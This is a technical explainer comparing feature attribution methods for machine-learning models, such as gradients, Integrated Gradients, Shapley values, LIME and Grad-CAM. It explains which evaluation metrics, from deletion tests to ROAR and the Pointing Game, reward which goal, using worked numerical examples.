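# Comparing attribution methods that have different goals, and matching evaluation metrics to those goals

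## What attribution methods compute and what each is meant to tell

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual outputs of machine-learning models. Each method takes a model and one input, such as a photograph, a sentence, or a loan application, and scores each part of the input by its importance to the model's output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over an image or a bar chart beside a row of data. Engineers use them to debug models, and companies show them to staff who must decide whether to act on a model's output.

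Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often give different numbers for the same prediction. Some of the disagreement is approximation error and noise, but much of it arises because "importance" has more than one meaning. It can mean how fast the output changes when a feature changes, or how much of the output a feature accounts for. A method that computes one of these exactly can be badly wrong about the other. Researchers compare methods using evaluation metrics, which take an attribution, a model and an input and score the attribution's quality. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing each method's goal, meaning what its numbers are supposed to measure.

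Let f be the model, a function that takes an input and returns a single number. The input x has d features x₁, …, x_d, which may be pixels, words or columns in a table. For a classifier, f is usually the score of one class before the last step that turns scores into probabilities. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of rival classes fell, and using the raw score avoids this. An attribution is a list φ₁, …, φ_d with one number per feature. Many methods also need a reference input x′, called a baseline in most papers, to represent the features being absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a draw from the training set, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image.

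### How fast the output changes

The simplest method is the gradient:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The gradient with respect to feature i, or output sensitivity, is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it to draw what they called saliency maps of images. They reasoned from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Near any given image, a deep network is approximated by a linear function whose weights are given by the gradient. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

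"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" describes its gradient maps as marking the pixels that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which is an exact description of output sensitivity. The paper adds that such pixels can be expected to lie on the object, which is a separate, empirical claim. When the maps were used to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, the top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the objects' locations. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, but the score measures only how well the maps find objects. For example, a network that relied on water to recognise boats would have a correct gradient and a poor localisation score.

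Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that, in a strict sense, partial derivatives do not explain a classifier's decision. They show which changes would make a picture more or less like a car, whereas someone looking at a picture the model has labelled "car" wants to know what in it supports that label. Samek, Binder and colleagues preferred layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score f(x) and redistributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. The total stays constant at each layer, so the pixels' shares add up to f(x). A negative share marks evidence against the class.

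Montavon, Samek and Müller make the same point algebraically in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). If the score of each feature is its squared derivative, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. The scores therefore divide the steepness of the function at x among the features, rather than its value there.

### How much of the output a feature accounts for

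*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the distinction with a linear model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. Suppose the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The first then accounts for 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars, and the second for 10,000. (The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000.) Ranking the investments by contribution therefore reverses their ranking by gradient, even though the model is the same.

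Ancona and colleagues called the gradient a "local" attribution and the split of the final capital a "global" one. These names are unfortunate because most of the field uses "local" for any explanation of a single prediction, which includes both. "Additive contribution" is a better name for the split, which gives each feature a share of the difference between the output and a reference output. They also wrote that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear, which seems inconsistent with their own linear example, where the two attributions rank the features in opposite orders. On a linear model, the contribution methods they studied all give the same result.

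The contribution method in the investment example is gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient × input multiplies the output's sensitivity to a feature by the feature's value. Practitioners have long debugged linear models by inspecting the same product, coefficient times value. Montavon, Samek and Müller showed that the products add up exactly to the output f(x) of a deep network if it consists of linear layers without constant terms and rectified linear units (ReLUs, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero). In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output. Most real networks have constant terms, so the sum only approximates f(x), sometimes badly.

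Integrated Gradients repairs this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between its actual and reference values. In practice, a computer estimates the average from the gradients at between 20 and 300 points on the line. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the reference. This property is called completeness (other authors call it summation-to-delta or, in game theory, efficiency). It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change from one end to the other.

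### A worked example

The single-feature model f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) rises steeply from the reference input x′ = 0 and then flattens out just below 1, as a classifier's confidence may do once it has plenty of evidence. At the input x = 1, the derivative 5·exp(−5x) is about 0.034, while the feature's contribution is f(1) − f(0) = 1 − exp(−5), or about 0.993. As the only feature, x accounts for the whole rise in the output, but a small change to x at this input barely changes the output.

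Both numbers are correct, and anyone can check them by experiment. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output by 0.0027, close to the 0.0034 that the derivative predicts. Treating 0.993 as a rate of change would predict an increase of 0.099, nearly forty times too much. Lowering x from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.993, whereas the derivative would suggest a fall of 0.034. Each number is the target quantity of one question, meaning the measurable quantity that answers it exactly, and is useless for the other question.

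Gradient times input is also 0.034 here, because x is 1. For this method, that value is an error, since the method is meant to divide the output among the features and here it leaves out 97% of it.

Sundararajan and colleagues used a kinked version of the same curve, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with input 2 and reference 0. The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, but the gradient at the input is zero. They treated this as a defect in the gradient because it violates their axiom Sensitivity(a), which they held every attribution method should satisfy. The axiom requires that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, took the other view of a closely related property, completeness. They noted that the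 gradient does not satisfy it, but was never meant to divide up the output. Their view is the better one, because someone searching for the smallest edit that would fool a classifier, one of the uses Ancona and colleagues gave for local attributions, needs to know that the output is flat at x. Zero is the right answer for that purpose, and Sensitivity(a) would rule it out.

Unlike the gradient, the contribution also depends on the reference input. With x′ = 0.5 instead of 0, the contribution in the smooth example drops from 0.993 to 0.075, because most of the increase in output occurs between 0 and 0.5. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients gives every pure black pixel an attribution of zero, regardless of how the pixel affects the network's output, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advised choosing a reference at which the model's output is close to zero,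 so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output itself. This makes the attributions easier to interpret, but several quite different inputs may meet the condition.

### Dividing the output between features that interact

Completeness determines the attribution when there is one feature, but when there are several it determines only the sum of their attributions. Methods designed to measure contribution can therefore divide that sum differently.

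Occlusion is the most direct of them:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ)

Occlusion measures how far the output falls when one feature is removed and the others are left unchanged. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering one patch of the image at a time and watching the classifier's output. They called this a "sensitivity analysis", which can be confusing because removing a whole patch is a large change and has little to do with a derivative. Ancona and colleagues showed that patch size strongly influences the result. In their example, the map highlighted the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were fairly large.

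The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper in game theory about how to share out the winnings of a team. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. In words: let the features arrive one at a time, note how much the output changes when feature i arrives, and average that change over all the possible orders of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it the popular framework called SHAP. They proved that, once one has fixed what it means for a feature to be missing, the Shapley value is the only additive attribution with three properties. It matches the model's output exactly, it gives nothing to missing features, and it never lowers a feature's attribution when the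 model changes so that the feature contributes more. The price is computation. An exact answer needs v(S) for all 2^d sets, which is over a million for twenty features, so software estimates it from a sample.

Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion give different attributions for f = min(x₁, x₂), an example from Sundararajan and colleagues with input (1, 3) and reference (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value is (½, ½), because the output changes only when the second feature is switched to its input value, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders. Occlusion gives (1, 1), because setting either feature to 0 brings the output to 0, so its attributions add up to twice the actual change.

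Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one of the first two splits is "somewhat subjective". They had argued that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice among methods that follow a path, because it alone treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims as stated. They offer four sets of axioms that do single the method out within a certain class, but these support choosing it only if one wants the properties the axioms require. More practically, Ancona and colleagues suggested that occlusion better describes the role of each feature taken alone, while Integrated Gradients better captures the effect of many features together.

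### Approximating the model with a simpler one

LIME starts from a different ambition. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted to replace the complicated model, near one prediction, by a simple model that a person can read. In the usual form the simple model is linear, g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is switched off, and

φ = the weights of the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

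L is the squared difference between g and f over a set of altered inputs, π gives more weight to altered inputs closer to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random, runs the model on each variant and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels, and LIME switches one off by filling it with the average of its surroundings.

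The weights are the slopes of the simple model that best approximates the original over some neighbourhood, so they change with the neighbourhood. In the one-feature example above, a line through the outputs at x = 0.5 and x = 1 has a slope of 0.15, which is neither the output sensitivity nor the contribution. This goal is still closely related to the previous one. Lundberg and Lee showed that with one particular choice of π, and no penalty for complexity, the same regression returns Shapley values exactly. LIME chooses π heuristically, and the resulting attributions need not add up to the output. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the idea to eight popular methods, including the plain gradient, by treating them as linear approximations over different neighbourhoods.

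The table below gives the results for both toy models. The LIME row uses on/off features with zero as the "off" value and no complexity penalty.

| Method | Goal | 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1 | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | output sensitivity | 0.034 | (1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | additive contribution | 0.034 | (1, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | additive contribution | 0.993 | (1, 0) |
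| Shapley value | additive contribution | 0.993 | (½, ½) |
| Occlusion | effect of removing one feature | 0.993 | (1, 1) |
| LIME | local approximation | 0.993 | equal weights, between ½ and 1 depending on π |

Two attribution methods that agree on one model may disagree on another. For example, Integrated Gradients matches occlusion on the first model but the plain gradient on the second.

Grad-CAM is missing from the table because it needs a convolutional network, the type of image model that slides small learned detectors across a picture. It is also the hardest of these methods to sort. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Write Aᵏ for the grid that shows where detector k in the last convolutional layer responds. Then

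φ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ), where αₖ is the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions in the grid

Grad-CAM weights each detector's response map by how strongly the class score depends on that detector, adds the weighted maps into one coarse heatmap, and sets negative values to zero with a ReLU. This resembles gradient times input, computed near the top of the network, but the values do not add up to the score, and the ReLU removes evidence against the class. Its inventors described the output as a localisation map that highlights important regions, and no equation defines what the value at a given location should equal. Grad-CAM also falls outside the scheme of Han and colleagues.

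### Helping a person decide

People often want to use attributions for purposes that are not part of these formulas. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME by asking people whether to trust a prediction, which of two classifiers to choose, and how to improve a bad one. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM by asking untrained users to tell a stronger network from a weaker one. Sundararajan and colleagues imagined a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a model's recommendation and can take the model's weaknesses into account.

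Supporting a decision is a use of attributions rather than something a formula computes, so any of the methods may serve, and a good fit depends on the task and the person as well as on the numbers. A developer looking for a spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on its X-rays, could find it with a gradient map or with occlusion. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied risk assessment, including the review of real financial transactions for fraud. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, saw a model's score and a bar chart of Shapley values and had to mark each case as risky or not. The researchers kept the screen identical and varied only which of eight definitions of the Shapley value they used to compute the bars.

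### What "absent" means

There are eight definitions to choose from despite the uniqueness theorem because the theorem takes v(S) as given. v(S) is the model's output "when only the features in S are present". Most models cannot run with features missing, so we have to fill in values for them, and how we do this changes what the attribution measures.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three main options. One can fill the gaps from a single reference input, as in the examples so far. One can fill them with values drawn from the data at large, without regard to the features that are present; this is the marginal version, which many papers call interventional. Or one can draw only values that go with the features present, so that a tall person gets a plausible weight. That is the conditional version, also known as observational:

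marginal: v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the whole dataset

conditional: v(S) = the average of f(X) over cases where X_S = x_S

The marginal and conditional versions coincide when the features are statistically independent, but can differ otherwise. Suppose the model is f = x₁, which does not use x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, follow a joint normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The marginal version gives (1, 0). In the conditional version, knowing only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁, and so of the output, from 0 to 0.8. This means x₂ contributes 0.8 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, even though the model does not use it, and that of x₁ is 0.6.

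In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in real data. They fitted a linear model to health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index zero credit. Conditional Shapley values gave it some credit and reduced the credit given to the other features.

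Researchers disagree about whether conditional attributions should give credit to features the model does not use. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), report that some researchers welcome credit for indirect influence, while others find it paradoxical for an unused feature to have any. Such credit can be useful in practice. If a lender has removed a protected attribute from its model but other columns still carry the same information, a conditional attribution can expose that, although Chen and colleagues admit that an ordinary correlation analysis would find it as well. Each version also has a technical drawback. The marginal version runs the model on impossible combinations, such as a toddler's height with an adult's weight, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. The conditional version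 requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is hard to get right when there are many.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional Shapley values are better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be true to the model or true to the data. They ran an experiment for each goal. For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their means, in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly how much the log odds change when the feature is set to its mean.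 The experiment therefore confirms that marginal values describe how the model computes its output, but it is weaker evidence that they are useful for advising applicants, who cannot change features such as their age.

To test how well each method explains the data, the researchers took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones. A Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, sometimes including the true cause, and conditional values give the dropped genes some credit. This is stronger evidence than the loan experiment because the right answer was fixed independently of either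 method. However, when the researchers replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, marginal values did about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation had taken six hours. A biologist who cares about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the attribution method.

Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for most uses, where the goal is to explain the model itself. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) avoids the choice between versions by splitting the value so that one explanation covers both the model and the dependencies between features.

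The fraud study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues uses fixed, marginal and conditional fillers, as well as one that draws the missing values only from cases to which the model gave a particular kind of output. If those cases are transactions the model scored as safe, the attribution explains why a payment got a high score when ordinary ones did not, which is a narrower question than why its score is above average.

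A value labeled "SHAP" may be based on either the conditional or the marginal average. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average, then suggested treating the features as independent to make the computation feasible, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. When features are correlated, this approximation measures something different from what the paper defined.

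## What each evaluation metric rewards

The attribution that would get the best possible score on an evaluation metric shows the metric's goal more reliably than its name does. Researchers describe many metrics as measures of "faithfulness" or "accuracy", even though these metrics compute different quantities. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) defines an attribution as "solving" a metric for a given input if no other attribution scores higher. Most metrics need only the model, the input and the attribution, so one can search for the attribution that solves them and use this search as an attribution method.

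Anyone can also turn an attribution method into a metric by scoring other attributions on how closely they match its output. The method would then get the best score by definition, so nobody would accept that score as evidence that the method is better. Several respected metrics also guarantee the best score to an existing method, which is easy to miss when the metric has its own name and formula.

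### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes features from the input, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. Samek and colleagues introduced it for images, where it often goes by the name Pixel Flipping. With L steps,

deletion score = (1/L) · Σₖ f(x without its k top-ranked features), for k = 1, …, L

A low score is good, because it means the output fell early. Samek and colleagues also removed the least relevant regions first, which should keep the output high for as long as possible, and measured the area between the two curves. *RISE* (2018) added the insertion test, which starts from an empty image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that removing the top-ranked pixels first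 tests the top of the ranking, while the reverse order tests the bottom. An attribution can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

These tests use the attribution only to rank the features, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the result. In a linear model, removing feature i lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, whichever other features have been removed. The best order therefore ranks features by this amount. Wang and Wang conclude that a deletion test is unsuitable for the gradient, which ranks features by wᵢ alone.

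When features interact, the best removal order is the one of the d! possible orders that lowers the output fastest, and there may be ties. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with zero as the reference, removing either feature lowers the output to 0. Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and occlusion therefore get the same deletion score here, even though their attributions differ.

Some researchers record the classifier's accuracy instead of its score for one class, which changes the goal again. Suppose that ears add 3 to the scores of both "cat" and "dog", while whiskers add 1 to "cat" only. Ears contribute more to the cat score, but only removing the whiskers reduces the cat's lead over the dog. Wang and Wang note that an attribution computed for one class contains no information about the others, so even a perfect attribution can fail a test based on accuracy.

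The colour that replaces removed pixels matters as much as the order in which they are removed. Like occlusion, a deletion test has to paint removed pixels some other colour, and the resulting picture may look like nothing in the training data. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes its answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. A deletion test would count those parts as important. Sridhar and colleagues fit a small linear correction to the model's outputs so that its predictions on masked images agree with those on whole ones. Attributions computed afterwards describe the corrected model, which may not be the one the user cares about.

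The score also depends on the shape of the removed area, so the test rewards removing scattered pixels as well as informative ones. Wang and Wang found that masking random pixels in ImageNet photographs initially lowered a network's output faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random masking removes isolated specks, while masking by Grad-CAM's ranking removes solid patches. Masking random pixels within the area Grad-CAM had highlighted lowered the output faster than either of the other methods.

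### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common metrics for text come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, and apply the same two ideas to words:

comprehensiveness = average over k of [ f(x) − f(x without its k top-ranked words) ]

sufficiency = average over k of [ f(x) − f(the k top-ranked words alone) ]

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, and both metrics depend only on how the words are ranked. Zhou and Shah looked for the ranking with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a classifier of film reviews. A 19-word sentence has too many rankings to try them all, so they used a beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

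| Attribution | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.004 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.162 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.369 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.369 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.527 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.438 |

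The last column shows the correlation between each word's attribution and the fall in output when only that word is removed. Occlusion defines attribution as that fall, so its perfect score is guaranteed. The beam search scores best in the other two columns because it optimises them directly, and the runners-up, LIME and SHAP, also work by deleting many combinations of words. These results don't show that the gradient is wrong about output sensitivity, because no column measures it.

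Zhou and Shah found little sign that the searched ranking exploits quirks of the formula and does badly on other metrics. For example, with the searched ranking, the classifier changed its decision after losing 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the other metrics in that comparison also remove words and measure how the output changes.

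A model can also be tuned to the metric. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects partly deleted texts so that the model can behave differently on them. On the Evidence Inference dataset, the procedure raised the comprehensiveness of a random attribution from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, stayed at 58.2. LIME scored 0.16 on the unaltered model. Comprehensiveness is therefore a poor basis for comparing explanations of different models, since part of the score reflects how each model responds to partly deleted text.

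### Sensitivity-n

Unlike the ranking metrics, Sensitivity-n uses the sizes of the attributions. Ancona and colleagues say that an attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

Sensitivity-n is the definition of occlusion when n = 1, and it is completeness when n = d, the total number of features. An attribution can rarely satisfy it for every n. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), n = 1 requires the attribution (1, 1), while n = 2 requires the two values to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the methods they studied satisfy every n only when the model behaves linearly.

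In practice, they draw 100 random sets of each size and report the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation. This loosens the requirement, because doubling every attribution, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the correlation for a given n unchanged. An attribution can therefore score 1 even if its values add up to the wrong total. The correlation rewards getting the differences between groups of features right, up to a common scale.

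Which method does well depends on n. Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew in all of Ancona and colleagues' experiments, which is part of why they prefer Integrated Gradients for large groups of features. The size of the unit removed also affects the scores. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports that, on a standard image network, all methods scored in the lowest tenth of the scale when the test removed single pixels. Removing tiles of 8 × 8 pixels raised the scores to about 0.3.

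### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalised this idea to any kind of change in the input. Let I be a random perturbation, a list of amounts to subtract from each feature. Then

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

The sum is the change in output that the attribution predicts, the square bracket is the actual change, and E averages over the chosen perturbations. Low infidelity is good. The best attribution is the solution of an ordinary least-squares problem, a regression of the output changes on the perturbations with no constant term:

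φ* = ( E[I Iᵀ] )⁻¹ · E[ I · (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]

The inverse exists if the perturbations vary in enough directions to tell the features apart. With one feature and a perturbation of fixed size s, the formula reduces to

φ* = [ f(x) − f(x − s) ] / s

which is the average slope between x − s and x. For the model f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, a perturbation of size 1 makes the ideal score 0.993, the feature's additive contribution. A size of 0.5 gives 0.151, a size of 0.1 gives 0.044, and as s shrinks towards zero the ideal approaches 0.034, the gradient.

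The same formula can therefore reward either goal, and changing the perturbation can reverse the ranking of two attributions. At size 1, the contribution has an infidelity of 0 and the gradient has an infidelity of 0.92. At size 0.1, the gradient's infidelity is about 0.000001 and the contribution's is 0.009. Mixing the sizes does not make the test neutral, because large perturbations cause large squared errors and dominate the average. If half the perturbations have size 1 and half have size 0.1, the ideal score is 0.984.

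Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar methods are optimal for particular perturbations:

| Perturbation | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| one feature at a time, by a vanishing amount | gradient |
| one feature at a time, down to zero | occlusion, after rescaling |
| random sets of features down to zero, with the Shapley weighting | Shapley value, after rescaling |
| all features at once, down to the reference input | any attribution that satisfies completeness, after rescaling |

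The rescaling is necessary because infidelity multiplies each score by the size of the perturbation, so the scores must be per unit of change. Without it, a comparison penalises contribution methods for the units of their scores. Rescaling makes no difference in the one-feature example because the distance from input to reference is 1. In the investment example, 100,000 dollars in the first investment contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital. If we enter that contribution as φ₁ and remove the investment, infidelity multiplies 105,000 by 100,000 and predicts a fall of 10.5 billion dollars. If we first divide the contribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the score is 1.05 and the predicted fall is 105,000 dollars, which is exact.

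In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, the method with the lowest infidelity depended strongly on the perturbation. When they removed random squares from images of handwritten digits, infidelity was 1.88 for Integrated Gradients, 1.20 for SHAP and 0.46 for a new method designed to be optimal for random squares. With the perturbations that define the Shapley value, SHAP had the lowest infidelity. A low infidelity is good evidence that an attribution predicts the model's response to the tested changes, but weak evidence that it predicts the response to others.

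### Removal with retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a deletion test meant to avoid the unfamiliar-input problem. ROAR computes an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The paper repeated this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels removed, training five networks each time. An attribution method scores better the further accuracy falls.

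The paper's control experiment shows why a correction such as retraining is needed. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut a trained network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the altered photographs still reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of what a network needs to classify the images, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike its training data.

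However, because ROAR retrains the model, it favors the ranking that removes information about the label from the data fastest, which may differ from how the original model relied on its inputs. Suppose a table contains two identical columns and a model uses only the left one. A faithful attribution gives all the credit to the left column. After we blank that column and retrain, the new model learns to use the right one, accuracy stays the same, and ROAR scores the faithful attribution as worthless. An attribution that wrongly credited both columns would score better, because removing both destroys the information.

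Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different model from the one the attribution explains. They argue that if the retrained model is less accurate, the removed inputs very likely informed the original model too. This is reasonable, because the original model's extra accuracy must have come from information that the remaining inputs lack. But if accuracy holds up, the original model may still have relied heavily on the removed inputs. For models that explicitly select features, they advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining. This would fix the test in the two-column example, but it requires knowing in advance which inputs the model ignores, which is rarely possible with a deep network.

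Gevaert and colleagues note that the shape or position of the masked region may also reveal the label, as when cutting a boat out of a photograph leaves a boat-shaped gap. They left ROAR out of their benchmark because they regard it as a test of attributions to the data. *GANMEX* (2020) draws the same distinction between ROAR and deletion without retraining. In an experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing alone raised an attribution map's ROAR performance to the level of Grad-CAM. Blurring a map cannot add information about the model, so the gain must come from the shape of the mask. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that blurry maps persistently score better under ROAR.

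ROAR suits someone who wants to know which features in a dataset contain information about the label. This is close to what Chen and colleagues call being "true to the data."

### Localisation tests

Localisation tests compare an attribution with human annotations. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the Pointing Game, in which an attribution scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object that people have marked in the image. The metric is the percentage of hits. It uses only the image, the annotation and the position of one pixel, so any map that peaks on the object scores a hit, even if it was produced without using the model.

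Wang and Wang showed that a correct explanation can fail the Pointing Game. They trained a sparse linear classifier on handwritten digits and drew boxes around the digits. In such a model, each pixel's exact contribution is wᵢxᵢ, and this attribution scored 100%. They then changed the weight of the top left pixel by the same amount for every digit class, until that pixel made the largest contribution to every class score. All the class scores rose equally, so the predictions did not change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The attribution was still exact, but its Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

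A fair objection to this example is that the corner pixel raises every class score equally, so it doesn't explain why the model chose 7 over 1. Crediting the pixel is accurate for a single class score, but an attribution for the difference between two class scores would give it no credit. The problem remains for models that do base their decisions on something outside the box, like the network that relied on water to recognise boats, because a correct attribution for such a model looks wrong to people.

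A faithful explanation matches what the model does, while a plausible one matches what people expect. When a model works the way people assume, a faithful explanation is also plausible, so the two properties are hard to tell apart. Otherwise, a plausibility metric gives the faithful explanation a lower score and may reward a misleading one. Someone searching for spurious features is looking for cases where the two properties diverge. *ERASER* reports agreement with human annotations separately from its faithfulness metrics, which avoids confusing the two.

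Wang and Wang describe a model that works in an implausible way. An untrained image network with random weights classifies about 0.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After they altered the photographs by amounts too small for people to see, it classified 99.956% correctly. An explanation that highlighted the dogs and boats in those pictures would look excellent but would be wrong, because the network relied on the alterations.

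An annotation can measure faithfulness if the researcher controls what the model learned. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and inserted words that matched the labels, so a model could succeed only by using the inserted words. LIME and occlusion found single inserted words perfectly. The results still depended on the goal. When both classes had an inserted sentence, the gradient placed 70% of the sentence's words among the top-ranked ones, slightly more than the 67% for the beam search. The gradient had come last among the real methods on comprehensiveness. When only one class had an inserted sentence, the beam search led by 92% to 77%. In that case, deleting the sentence turns the review into a typical example of the other class, which is the kind of change comprehensiveness measures.

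### Randomisation checks

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputing the attribution map. If the map still looks the same, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. An edge detector rightly fails this check, though it may do well in the Pointing Game.

Randomisation metrics give the best score to an attribution that changes completely when the model is randomised. Random noise generated afresh each time would also score well while explaining nothing, so a better score does not mean a better explanation. Gevaert and colleagues therefore treat randomisation as a pass/fail check. Passing is necessary for an explanation of a trained model, but far from sufficient.

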